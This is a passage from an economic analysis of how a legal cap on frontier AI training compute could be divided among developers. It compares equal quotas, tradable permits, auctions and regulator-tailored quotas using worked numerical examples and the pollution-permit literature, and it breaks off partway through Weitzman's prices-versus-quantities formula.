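- **Algorithms and staff.** A developer with better methods gets more from each operation. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier at a fraction of the usual training cost. Staff matter in the same way. Huxiu reports that xAI's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five by May 2026. It is hard to believe that a team of five would get as much out of another 10²⁶ FLOP as a full one.
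- **Customers.** Anthropic planned for tenfold annual growth and saw revenue and usage grow at an 80-fold annual rate in early 2026, its chief executive said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). More customers make a better model more valuable, but they also raise the cost of using chips for training. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that it turns paying customers away to keep compute for research, so at Anthropic the first effect seems to be winning.
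- **Capital.** Money determines how many chips a developer can buy and how long it can wait for a return. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public when it signed the leases, and wanted to show investors a prominent customer, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*. Some of its eagerness to rent may have reflected this.
- **Stage of a model generation.** Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because xAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2, as Willison (2026) records in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. A developer in the middle of a large run needs far more compute than one that has just finished. Under an equal annual quota, the second may leave part of its quota idle while the first runs out.

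Most of these differences change within a year or two, so a regulator would have to measure them repeatedly. They also exist inside companies. *Quota Marketplace* (2026), which describes Google's internal market for AI chips, treats differing values as inevitable.

### Willingness to pay and deep pockets

Everything so far has treated a developer's willingness to pay as a measure of what it gains. A rich company might simply outbid a poorer one that would make better use of the compute. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, make a related complaint about access to finished models, which the market gives to whoever will pay. (Their main concern is uses with a high social value and little revenue, such as research on antibiotic resistance, which is a separate matter.)

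Differences in developers' wealth can reverse the market's advantage if they distort bids enough. Suppose A, B and C bid as though their aᵢ were 10, 7 and 4, so that a market gives them 7, 4 and 1 units, but the differences in their bids come entirely from their bank balances, and each would gain as much as B from the same amount of compute. Equal quotas of 4 units are then the best division and yield 60. The market yields 51, which is 9 less than the quotas and so reverses its earlier advantage of 9.

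If half of each gap in bids reflects a real difference in gain, the true aᵢ are 8.5, 7 and 5.5, and both methods yield 60. So dividing the cap by willingness to pay beats equal quotas if more than half of each gap is real. That seems likely, since investors give more money to developers they expect to earn more.

Investors can be wrong, and some companies can pay for AI out of other businesses. But equal quotas do little for a developer that is short of cash, because it still has to pay for chips. At October's rental prices, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost at least $1.25 billion, and a company that can't raise money for permits will struggle to raise that much. If the government gives out permits free, a poor developer needs no cash to keep them, whereas in an auction it has to outbid the others.

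### The case for equal quotas

Equal quotas are simple because the regulator only has to set one ceiling and measure each company's compute, without knowing anything about their businesses. Newell and Stavins warn that a market can cost more to run than a fixed rule, and that its participants may behave strategically. In the example, a market is better than the best uniform ceiling only if it costs less than 6.75 per period. To be better than a well-chosen percentage cut with honest baselines, it would have to cost less than about 1.5.

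Uniform rules also leave officials less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for compute limits in general, as opposed to case-by-case judgements of each company's risk. A government can't easily punish a developer it dislikes with a rule that applies to every developer. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but this would be easier to expose, because the company's compute is either over the limit or it isn't. Quotas tailored to each developer would lose much of this protection.

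Developers with quotas also don't depend on their rivals. Musk has reserved the right to take back the compute he rents out if a tenant's AI harms humanity, and Willison assumes Musk would decide what counts as harm. With so few developers, buyers of permits might face similar pressure from sellers, although a completed sale would be harder to reverse than a lease. Equal quotas also limit the concentration of power by keeping developers closer in size.

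Equal quotas can still impose unequal losses, however. Compared with no limit, a quota of 4 costs A 18 in private value, B 4.5 and C nothing. A government could even use a uniform rule to target one company, since a ceiling of 7 would restrict only A. This works only against the largest developer, so a uniform rule still gives partial protection against favouritism. The largest developer would also have a reason to split into two companies with a quota each, so the law would have to count companies under common ownership as one.

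## How permit trading moves compute between developers

Suppose the government replaces each developer's quota of 4 units with 4 tradable permits. Each developer can still train with 4 units, but C can now sell some of its permits to A, which values extra compute more.

At a permit price of p, each developer wants aᵢ − p permits, the amount at which its marginal value equals p. Together the three want 21 − 3p. At a price of 2 they want 15 but only 12 exist, so competition pushes the price up. At a price of 4 they want only 9, so sellers have to accept less. The price settles at 3, where they want 12. A wants 7 permits and buys 3, C wants 1 and sells 3, and B already has the 4 it wants.

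A pays C 9 for the three permits. The extra compute is worth 13.5 to A and 4.5 to C, so each gains 4.5. Their combined gain of 9 equals the loss under equal quotas.

### Who gets the scarcity rent

The government could instead auction all 12 permits at a single price. The developers' demand for permits is unchanged, so the price is again 3 and they again train 7, 4 and 1 units. Getting permits free doesn't change these choices, because a developer that uses a free permit gives up the 3 it could have earned by selling it. The auction raises 36, which is the whole scarcity rent. The table shows what each party has after all permit payments.

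| | A | B | C | Treasury | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 50 | 24.5 | 8 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Equal quotas | 32 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| Equal free permits, then trade | 36.5 | 20 | 12.5 | 0 | 69 |
| Auction | 24.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 36 | 69 |

With free permits, C does better than it would with no cap, because the cap gives it something scarce to sell. A small developer might therefore support a cap that its larger rivals oppose.

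All three developers would prefer equal quotas to an auction, even though the auction divides compute better, because they would pay 36 in rent, four times the gain from trade. To leave them all as well off as under quotas, the government could give A and C 2.5 free permits each, give B 4, and auction the other 3. The treasury would then collect 9, the entire gain from trade. The government would need to know the developers' private values to set these amounts exactly, but the example suggests that most of the permits might have to be free to win the industry's consent.

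Legislators can also use free permits to win votes without making the scheme less efficient, because the final division of permits does not depend on the initial one. Hahn and Stavins (2010) call this the "independence property" in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, and consider it an essential reason why democracies have adopted permit markets. In 1990 Congress gave extra sulphur permits to Ohio power companies, which burned high-sulphur coal, and gained the support of the state's senator John Glenn.

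The case for auctioning permits is mostly about distribution. Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income that goes to physical capital, including compute and robots, to approach 100% once AI can do all essential work. If they are even partly right, the scarcity rent from permits could become very large, and giving it to developers' shareholders would be hard to defend.

### Montgomery's theorem

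The example illustrates a general theorem with roots in the 1960s. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is costless, a polluter and its victim will reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Thomas Crocker in 1966 and John Dales in 1968 proposed permits that polluters could trade. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) gave the first rigorous proof that such a market has a competitive equilibrium and that this equilibrium meets the pollution limit at the least cost to the firms.

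Montgomery began from Kenneth Arrow's result that markets could in principle deal with harm to others if each kind of harm, from each producer to each sufferer, were a separate commodity. The result was pessimistic because each of those markets would have one buyer and one seller, and nothing would force them to behave competitively. Permits help because every regulated firm trades the same commodity. A permit market for frontier training would have more traders than Arrow's markets, though perhaps only three or four.

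The efficiency part of the proof is short. Suppose that at a price p, the developers choose to train amounts xᵢ that use up the whole cap Q. Let yᵢ be any other division of the cap. Each developer could have chosen yᵢ at the same price and didn't, so

Vᵢ(xᵢ) − pxᵢ ≥ Vᵢ(yᵢ) − pyᵢ.

When we sum this over all developers, the payments total pQ on both sides and cancel, so the total private value of the xᵢ is at least as large as that of any other division. A developer's free permits are worth the same amount at price p whatever it chooses, so they don't affect the argument. A regulator that knew every private value could assign 7, 4 and 1 directly, but the market reaches this division without anyone knowing every value.

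The proof doesn't use diminishing returns. It relies on four other premises:

- There is a price at which developers want exactly the permits on offer.
- No developer can influence that price.
- Developers care about their own compute and their money, and not about how much their rivals train.
- They can find the price and trade at no cost, even though each knows only its own private value.

Each of these is doubtful for frontier AI, though some failures cost much more than others.

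### Developers large enough to move the price

Economists worry about market power even in permit markets with far more traders than a compute permit market would have. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) notes that four firms received 43% of the permits in the first phase of the American sulphur dioxide market. Four frontier developers might hold nearly all of the compute permits.

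*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn, 1982; published as a journal article in 1984) models one large firm trading with many small ones that take the price as given. If the large firm needs to buy permits, it buys too few, because each extra purchase raises the price it pays for all the others. If it has permits to spare, it sells too few, to keep the price up. The distortion disappears only if the firm starts with exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market.

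Suppose A behaves like Hahn's large firm, and B and C take the price as given. Together, B and C hold 8 permits and want 11 − 2p, so they sell 2p − 3 to A. To train x units, A must pay (x − 1)/2 per permit, and each extra permit it buys raises the price of all its purchases by 0.5. A's best choice is 6.25 units, at a price of 2.625. The next permit would then cost A 3.75, including the higher price on the 2.25 permits it already buys, which equals the value to A of the next unit of compute.

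Total private value is then 68.58, so A's buying power reduces the gain from trade by about 5%. Compared with competitive trading, A gains 0.56 and C loses 1.05. B gains slightly because it can now buy some cheap permits.

More generally, if A starts with e permits and the other two hold the rest, A ends up with 7 − (7 − e)/4 units. This leaves a quarter of the gap between its starting permits and its best amount unfilled. An auction therefore does worse than equal free permits when A has buying power, because A starts with no permits and must buy every unit, so it gains more from a low price. If B and C bid their true values, A takes only 5.25 units, the price falls to 2.125, and about a quarter of the gain from trade is lost.

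B and C would probably try to influence the price too. In Malueg and Yates's (2009) model, as Montero describes it, every firm submits a schedule of the permits it would trade at each price, and a market maker finds the price at which supply equals demand. Buyers understate what permits are worth to them, and sellers overstate it. If each developer can shift its schedule up or down but can't change its slope, A and C trade 2 permits instead of 3.

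| Who influences the price | Source of permits | A | B | C | Price | Total private value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Either | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 69 |
| A alone | 4 free each | 6.25 | 4.375 | 1.375 | 2.625 | 68.58 |
| A alone | Auction | 5.25 | 4.875 | 1.875 | 2.125 | 66.70 |
| All three | 4 free each | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 68 |
| All three | Auction | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 68 |

When n developers all behave this way and their marginal values fall at the same rate, they lose 1/n² of the gain from trade, which is a quarter with two developers, a ninth with three and about 3% with six. Even in the worst row of the table, trading adds 6.7 to the 60 that quotas produce, so market power looks like a fairly weak argument for quotas. It is a stronger argument against relying on auction revenue, which falls from 36 to 12 when all three developers understate their bids. These results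 are also less certain than they appear in the table, since many outcomes are possible, including the competitive one, if firms can choose the slope of their schedules as well, as Montero points out.

Letting developers save permits for later years would limit a large buyer's power. Small holders won't sell cheaply today if they expect the price to rise, so the buyer can't hold the price down for long. In a numerical example by Liski and Montero, a large buyer with no stored permits lowers the opening price by only about 4%, while a large seller that owns the whole stock raises it by 55%. But saved permits have a serious drawback for AI safety, because several developers could save for years and then train very large models at the same time, using far more compute than the annual cap.

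Montero has also proposed an auction that removes the incentive to underbid. The government sells permits at a single price and then gives each bidder a rebate, so that the bidder pays what its permits would have been worth to the others. If A were absent, B and C would train 7 and 4 units, worth 32.5 to them in total. With A in the market they train 4 and 1, worth 23.5, so A pays the difference of 9. By the same calculation, B pays 8 and C pays 2.75. A developer's bid affects its payment only through the number of permits it wins, so it does best by bidding its true value. But revenue falls to 19.75, and the largest developer pays about 1.3 per permit while the smallest pays 2.75, which a government would have trouble defending in public.

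### Buying permits to shut out rivals

A large developer might also buy permits to keep them from its competitors. Misiolek and Elder pointed out in 1989 that a polluting firm that dominates its product market may buy extra permits because expensive permits raise its rivals' costs.

Suppose A, which holds 4 free permits, can charge its customers more when B and C have weaker models, and gains 4 for each unit of compute they lack. A then trains 8.25 units, the permit price rises to 3.625, and C is left with less than half a unit. Total private value, not counting the extra money from customers, falls to 67.8. If A's gain were 5.5 per unit or more, C would stop training. If it were 1.5, A's motive to exclude rivals would exactly cancel its motive to keep the permit price low, and A would train the ideal 7 units.

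Montero doubts that the motive to exclude rivals changes permit trading much. In his numerical example, a firm that dominates both the permit and product markets trades the same number of permits as one that dominates only the permit market, because it also cuts its own output and so needs fewer permits. But the product's price in that example depends on the quantity sold, whereas AI developers compete largely on model quality, so they could gain more from keeping compute from a rival.

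Exclusion lowers welfare only slightly in the formula, but it would worry people concerned about concentrated power. A limit on holdings would remedy this. If no developer could use more than half of the cap, A would train 6 units, B 4.5 and C 1.5. Total private value would be 68.25, which preserves more than 90% of the gain from trade.

A seller's view of a rival can also affect whether it sells. C might refuse to sell to A at a price of 3 because it thinks A is reckless, or because a stronger A would take its customers. SpaceX was willing to rent compute to a direct competitor, but it can take its chips back, whereas a seller of permits could not take back the permits.

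### Antitrust law

Developers can't easily set up a permit market on their own. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety, possibly including limits on training compute. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output among competitors under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. If a court found that the agreement's sole purpose was to restrict output, the agreement would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support.

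A cap set by law avoids most of this problem, because the government restricts output and the developers only trade what the law allows. Competitors would still regularly discuss how much compute they need when they trade, and joint bidding would remain legally risky, since bid rigging is also automatically illegal. The treasury would lose the most from joint bidding. If A, B and C bid as one at an ordinary auction, they could buy all 12 permits for almost nothing and then divide them efficiently. Total private value would still be 69, but the government would lose the 36 in revenue.

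### Bargaining with private information

With only a few traders, developers may negotiate each permit sale instead of trading at a market price. A and C might then fail to trade even when both could gain, because neither knows what a permit is worth to the other.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem is unavoidable in a simple setting. A seller has one item and a buyer wants it. Each knows only what the item is worth to itself, and the ranges of possible values overlap. No bargaining rules can ensure that the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone is forced to take part. Each party will reveal its true value only if it profits from doing so, and the profits required add up to more than the trade produces.

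In their main example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible rules produce a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. One way to achieve this is for each side to name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade at the average of the two. A seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and the sale falls through. The two sides miss 44% of the sales that should happen, but these are mostly the least valuable ones, so the loss is only 16% of the possible gain.

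Permits are divisible, and developers in the running example have quadratic values for them. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended the inefficiency result to a divisible good with similar values. Bargaining is again inefficient, and on average the parties trade too little, so the outcome stays too close to the starting allocation. In a permit market, the initial division of permits would therefore affect the final one.

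The initial division of permits can also help trade reach an efficient outcome. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied partners who jointly own an asset and want it to go to whoever values it most. Efficient trade is always possible if they own equal shares, but impossible if one partner owns everything, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. A sole owner knows it will be the seller, so it gains by exaggerating how much it values the asset. A partner with an equal share might end up buying or selling, so it risks buying at too high a price if it exaggerates its value and selling too cheaply if it understates it.

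The partnership model assumes that half of the asset is worth half as much as the whole, which isn't true of compute with diminishing returns. But equal shares also work in the running example's model. Suppose that A, B and C each have 4 permits, that each aᵢ is an independent draw from the same distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², and that all three always train. A developer with value a expects to end up with 4 + ⅔(a − μ) permits. For it to do best by reporting a truthfully, its expected gain from taking part has to change with a at the rate ⅔(a − μ), the number of permits it expects to buy. The smallest gain that meets this condition and is never negative is (a − μ)²/3, which averages σ²/3 per developer, or σ² for all three. The expected gain from trade, by the formula for the loss from equal quotas, is also σ², which is just enough to give all three developers these gains.

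The assumption that everyone's value comes from the same distribution is much harder to accept for AI. If everybody expects A, B and C to want 7, 4 and 1 permits, the same calculation favours giving them those amounts as starting shares. Hahn's result on market power leads to the same recommendation, so a regulator worried about private information or market power should give developers roughly what it expects them to use. Equal shares are the natural choice only when nobody knows who will need the most. They can also work when developers can guess each other's values closely, because they have little private information to exploit.

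Other results make the problem look less severe. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that if the buyer's median value is higher than the seller's, a fixed price between the two medians secures at least half of the possible gain. The regulator could publish such a price. McAfee also finds that the share of the possible gain that is lost tends to be largest when that gain is small. He cites work showing that efficient trade can become possible when the parties' values are correlated. Developers' values probably are correlated, because a better algorithm or a surge in demand for AI tends to raise them all.

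### Transaction costs

Finding a partner, negotiating and getting approval also cost money. In *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control* (Resources), Robert Stavins explains that these costs also prevent some useful trades. If every permit traded costs 1 in fees, A and C trade 2.5 permits instead of 3. They spend 2.5 on fees and lose another 0.25 in gains from the half permit they no longer trade.

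Search costs should be small for a few developers that already know each other. Government approval requirements are a bigger risk to trading. Stavins blames administrative requirements for eliminating the gains from a water pollution market on Wisconsin's Fox River, and advises against requiring firms to get approval before each trade. An AI regulator might want to approve every trade for security reasons, but if approval took months, a developer could miss the period when it needed the compute.

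### Training runs that can't be divided

The premise whose failure could matter most is that a market-clearing price exists. In the earlier example, two developers each need 8 units for a useful run, so equal quotas of 6 under a cap of 12 produce nothing. Suppose a run is worth 40 to developer D and 30 to developer E. The best use of the cap is to let D train, which yields 40.

No single price leads to this result. Below 3.75 per permit, each developer wants 8 permits and there are too few for both. Between 3.75 and 5, only D wants them, and 4 go unsold. Above 5, nobody buys. If sellers cut the price below 3.75 to sell the remaining 4, E wants permits again and the shortage returns.

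If D and E start with 6 permits each, each needs only 2 more to train. If D had no other way to train, it would pay up to 40 for those 2 permits, or 20 per permit, even though its run is worth only 5 per unit. E knows this and may hold out for most of the money, and they may fail to agree. Cramton and colleagues' bidding game would solve this. Each developer names a sum, and the higher bidder gets the permits and pays the other the difference. If each believes that the other's run is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 50, D bids 16 and E bids 9. D gets the permits, pays 7, and keeps 33 of the 40 its run is worth. Drawing lots and allowing resale would be less reliable, because the winner would own all the permits.

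A *package auction* lets developers bid for bundles, such as bidding 40 for 8 permits and nothing for fewer. The auctioneer picks the combination of bids with the highest total value. This protects D from buying 6 permits and then failing to get the other 2. If D pays what its permits would have been worth to others, as in Montero's auction, it pays 30.

The auction could also sell the 4 leftover permits to C from the running example, and C would gain 8 by using them. But that training would do more harm than it is worth, so the regulator should refuse bids below the marginal harm of 3 per permit. C would then buy only one.

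Finding the best combination of bids is easy with so few bidders. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan by the exchange company OneChronos and a firm led by Paul Milgrom, who won a Nobel prize for his work on auctions, to sell chip time this way. A buyer could ask for an uninterrupted stretch of time, or offer to accept more hours on older chips at a slightly lower price. A permit auction would be simpler, since a unit of training compute counts the same on any chip. Reuters reported that in 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked for comments on a related market, compute derivatives, and on the risk of manipulation there.

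Quotas can accommodate indivisible runs if the regulator sets them at the right size. Quotas of 8 would allow both runs, worth 70, but would raise total compute to 16. Alternatively, developers could save unused quota. With 6 units a year each, D and E could both train in the second year, but they would use 16 units that year and sit idle in the first.

It isn't clear how indivisible training runs are. A developer with 6 units of compute instead of 8 can train a somewhat weaker model, and much of its compute goes to small experiments that are easy to cut back. Runs are close to indivisible only if a model has to match the best in the world to earn anything. The closer they are to indivisible, the more compute equal quotas waste when they fall just short of a full run, and the more a permit market needs package bids, which are all-or-nothing bids for a set of permits.

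## When a fully informed regulator matches the market

A regulator that knew exactly what compute was worth to every developer would not need a permit market. It could give A, B and C non-transferable quotas of 7, 4 and 1 units, and the developers would produce the same total private value, 69, as they do under competitive trading. Quotas produce less value than trading only if they are uniform or the regulator sets them with poor information.

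### The equivalence

Suppose the regulator gives each developer i a quota of exactly xᵢ*, its share in the division of the cap that maximizes total private value. No developer gains by using less than its quota, because if one did, using less would also raise total private value, and xᵢ* would not have been its share in the best division. So every developer uses its whole quota, and total private value reaches its maximum. A competitive market reaches the same maximum, by Montgomery's theorem.

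The regulator can do better than a real market, because it could assign as quotas any division that trading produces. If A uses its buying power to hold the permit price down, trading yields 68.58, while the informed regulator still gets 69. When D and E each need 8 units for a run and the cap is 12, the regulator gives 8 units to D.

Weitzman (1974) points out in *Prices vs. Quantities* that a planner with complete knowledge gets the same result from prices as from orders. So any advantage of one method over the other has to come from what the planner doesn't know.

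Two differences remain even if the regulator starts with perfect information. One is who holds the scarcity rent. Under tailored quotas the developers keep it in proportion to their compute, so A gets 21 of the 36. A's private value is 45.5, compared with 36.5 if it starts with 4 free permits and buys 3. C's is 3.5 instead of 12.5. If the regulator charged 3 per unit of quota, everyone would end up where an auction leaves them. *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change* (2023) gives an example in which two people share the available electricity equally under one allocation of emission rights, but the owner of a single firm gets all of it under another.

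The other difference appears when values change after the regulator has set the quotas. Suppose B finds a better training method and its a rises from 7 to 10. The best division is now 6, 6 and 0, worth 84, and permit holders would reach it by trading. Under the old quotas of 7, 4 and 1, the total is 81. If the method had leaked and raised a by 3 for all three developers, the old quotas would still be the best division, so tailored quotas go out of date only when developers' values change relative to one another.

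### A partly informed regulator

If the regulator believes the developers' a values are 8, 8 and 5 when they are really 10, 7 and 4, it assigns quotas of 5, 5 and 2. A then produces 37.5, B 22.5 and C 6, for a total of 66, which is 3 below the best division and 6 above equal quotas.

The loss follows the same formula as the loss from equal quotas. Let eᵢ be the regulator's error, its estimate of aᵢ minus the true value, and let ē be the average error. The regulator gives developer i the amount Q/n plus (estimate − average estimate)/b, while the best amount is Q/n + (aᵢ − ā)/b. The gap between them is (eᵢ − ē)/b, so

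loss = Σ(eᵢ − ē)²/(2b).

In the example, the errors are −2, 1 and 1, so the loss is (4 + 1 + 1)/2 = 3. A regulator that believes all developers are identical sets equal quotas, and its errors vary exactly as much as the true values do. Tailored quotas therefore beat equal ones when the regulator's errors vary less than the true values. As before, the formula assumes that marginal value falls at the same known rate b for every developer and that developers use their whole quotas.

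An error that is the same for every developer does no harm here. A regulator that overestimates every aᵢ by 5 still assigns 7, 4 and 1. Misjudging developers relative to each other does reduce welfare. A regulator that knows C's value but confuses A with B assigns 4, 7 and 1, and the total is 60, the same as under equal quotas.

A regulator that knows its estimates are noisy can do better by moving each one part of the way towards the average, keeping only a fraction w of the difference. Suppose the true aᵢ vary with variance σ² and the errors are independent of them, with variance v. With three developers and b = 1, equal quotas lose σ² on average, quotas based on the raw estimates lose v, and quotas based on the adjusted estimates lose w²v + (1 − w)²σ². This last loss is smallest at w = σ²/(σ² + v), where it equals σ²v/(σ² + v), which is less than either v or σ². The table uses σ² = 9 so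 that equal quotas lose 9 on average, as in the running example.

| Variance of errors | Best weight on estimates | Loss, raw estimates | Loss, discounted estimates | Loss, equal quotas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 18 | 0.33 | 18 | 6 | 9 |

(The figures for large errors are rough, because the formula allows negative quotas.)

A regulator that discounts its estimates properly does no worse than equal quotas on average, however bad the estimates are. The discount doesn't have to be exact, because the expression for the loss implies that any positive weight on the estimates below twice the best weight beats equal quotas. This is a fairly strong argument for some tailoring of quotas, but it depends on the errors being independent of who the developer is. They won't be independent if the developers supply the estimates.

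### Why developers exaggerate

If quotas are free and depend on what developers report, every developer that wants more compute gains by exaggerating how much it values compute. Suppose C reports a value of 7 instead of 4 and the regulator believes it. The regulator then assigns 6 to A, 3 to B and 3 to C. C gains 4, A and B lose 3.5 each, and total private value falls from 69 to 66.

A and B can do the same, so the reports rise to the highest figure the regulator will accept. If that figure is 10, all three report 10 and receive 4 units each, and the total is back to 60. More generally, if a higher report brings more free compute, a developer that wants more will always send the higher report, so the regulator learns nothing from it.

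*Dynamic Mechanism Design For A Global Commons* reaches a similar result for countries that share a natural resource and privately know how much they need it. With complete information, the best quotas give more to countries that value consumption more. When needs are private, the best quotas that countries will comply with are the same for otherwise identical countries, even as their needs diverge. This justifies equal quotas better than simplicity does, but only where the regulator can't charge money and has no evidence of need beyond what countries report.

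An AI regulator would have some other evidence, such as chip purchases, rental contracts and past training runs. Weitzman observes that producers can distort their plans in advance but can't disguise the facts later, if the planner monitors the right thing. Under a tax or a permit scheme, the regulator needs to monitor how much compute each developer used, while under quotas it needs to monitor what the compute was worth, which is much harder to see from outside.

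### Making reports costly

The simplest remedy is to charge for compute. Suppose C again acts as though its a were 7, but this time in an auction of 12 permits. The price rises from 3 to 4, and C pays 12 for 3 permits that are worth 7.5 to it. It loses 4.5, whereas it would have gained 0.5 by bidding honestly.

Charging for permits replaces developers' incentive to overstate the value of compute with a weaker incentive to understate it, since large buyers want a low price. The carbon markets described in *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition* (2019) all sell permits at a single price, even though bidding one's true value is not the best strategy in such auctions. Misreporting also affects the size of the cap, because developers that expect to buy permits want the regulator to believe that compute is very valuable so that it will issue more.

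Evan Kwerel proposed a way round this in 1977. Suppose marginal harm rises with total compute and equals Q/4, so that it is 3 at a cap of 12 and 12 is still the best cap. The regulator asks developers for their values, sets the cap where the reported shadow price equals marginal harm, and sells the permits. It also promises to buy back any permit at that marginal harm. There are three cases:

- If developers tell the truth, the cap is 12 and the price is 3.
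- If they all overstate their values by 1.75, the cap is 15 and the buyback price is 3.75. Nobody will sell a permit for less than the regulator pays, so the market price is 3.75 too.
- If they all understate by 1.75, the cap is 9 and the price is 4.

Either lie makes permits more expensive, so developers that have to buy them do best by telling the truth. The scheme fails if developers get their permits free, since a net seller gains from a high price. It also assumes that no developer can move the price alone, which is hard to believe with only three or four of them.

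In 1980 Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin described a scheme without that assumption. Each firm pays for all the damage its presence does to others, including the value its rivals lose. A firm then does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the other firms report. In the running example, where each unit does harm of 3 and the regulator chooses the cap from the reports, every developer pays 3 per unit, so the scheme is a compute tax. The scheme is more complicated when marginal harm rises, because A's compute then leaves less room for B and C.

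Montero (2008), in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons*, gets the same incentives from the auction with rebates described earlier. In the full version, the regulator doesn't fix the number of permits in advance but sells as many as the bids justify, given marginal harm. With marginal harm of Q/4, it sells 12 permits at 3 each and collects 36. It returns about 4.1 to A, 1.3 to B and 0.1 to C, and keeps 30.5. If the number of permits were fixed at 12, it would keep only 19.75, because each permit A won would be one fewer for B or C. Montero finds that bidding the truth is best even for firms that collude, which would matter a great deal in an industry with so few firms. In the 2006 working paper version, he calls earlier truth-telling schemes "of limited use".

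### Hayek's argument and its critics

Even honest developers may be unable to tell a regulator what it needs to know. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much economic knowledge is about particular circumstances of time and place. It is spread among many people and out of date before anyone can pass it to a central planner. Prices remove the need to pass it on. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know why it is scarce. Similarly, if C's latest experiment fails, C can sell permits that week without explaining the failure to anyone.

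Weitzman argues that a planner needs exactly the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantities. He also points out that companies rarely allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting divisions maximize profit. Ford and General Motors tried this on a limited scale, then went back to ordinary planning.

The first objection is a good one against a compute tax, because the government has to set the rate. It is weaker against permits, because traders set the price. The second objection is weaker than it was in 1974, because Google now runs an internal market for its AI chips. Weitzman also relies on Hayek's point. In his model, planners are uncertain about costs partly because they lack knowledge of particular circumstances, and he cites Hayek on this.

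Hayek's argument is probably weaker for frontier AI than for tin, because there are a handful of developers rather than thousands of users. A regulator with auditors inside each company could learn a fair amount, but it would have to update that information constantly.

### How large the cap should be

Trading only determines how the cap is divided. The right size for the cap also depends on external harm, which the permit price doesn't measure. Permit prices at several caps would show how fast the shadow price falls as the cap rises, but regulators under either system would still have to estimate the harm.

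Setting the wrong cap can reduce welfare more than dividing the cap badly. Suppose each unit of compute actually does harm of 6 instead of 3. The best cap is then 5 units, which gives welfare of 8.5. If the regulator kept the cap at 12, welfare would be −3 even with perfect trading, a loss of 11.5. Dividing the 12 units into equal quotas instead of allowing trade loses 9.

Nobody seems to have published a formal model of tradable permits for training compute, although the World Economic Forum lists such permits among Christoph's research interests. The inference allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose are partly tailored to each company, because the regulator could lower a company's adjustment factor for past violations or monopolistic behaviour. Since companies could trade the allowances, a badly chosen factor would mainly change who gets the money.

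*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is the closest formal work on how strict a limit should be. It models one lab that divides growing compute among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe from every later model. The regulator promises that this monthly chance will not exceed a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late.

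The regulator can keep to both the danger ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. In Gan's scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without new safety knowledge. At the assumed productivity, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months and need at least 17.2 months to meet the ceiling. The regulator has 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

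One policy that can work is to do only safety research at first and then repeat the original development path. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a lab that starts a year late needs an eighth of its compute to keep to that path instead of half, and can use most of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, it reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. These numbers are only as reliable as the judgements used to produce them, but they suggest that a regulator choosing a cap would learn more from studying safety research than the permit market.

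### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman's paper is best known for comparing price and quantity regulation when the regulator is uncertain. Here that means comparing a compute tax with a cap, whether the cap uses permits or perfectly tailored quotas.

Let the shadow price fall at rate β as the cap rises (1/3 in the running example), and let marginal harm rise at rate h. The regulator sets the tax or the cap at the level it expects to be best, and every developer's marginal value then turns out to be higher than expected by u. Under the cap, total compute doesn't change. Under the tax, developers train u/β extra units. The first of these adds u to welfare, and each further one adds less, at a rate of β + h, because it is worth less and does more harm. Summing over the extra units gives u²(β − h)/(2β²). The formula is the same if marginal values are lower than expected, so on average the advantage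 of the tax is

Δ = σ²(β − h)/(2β²),

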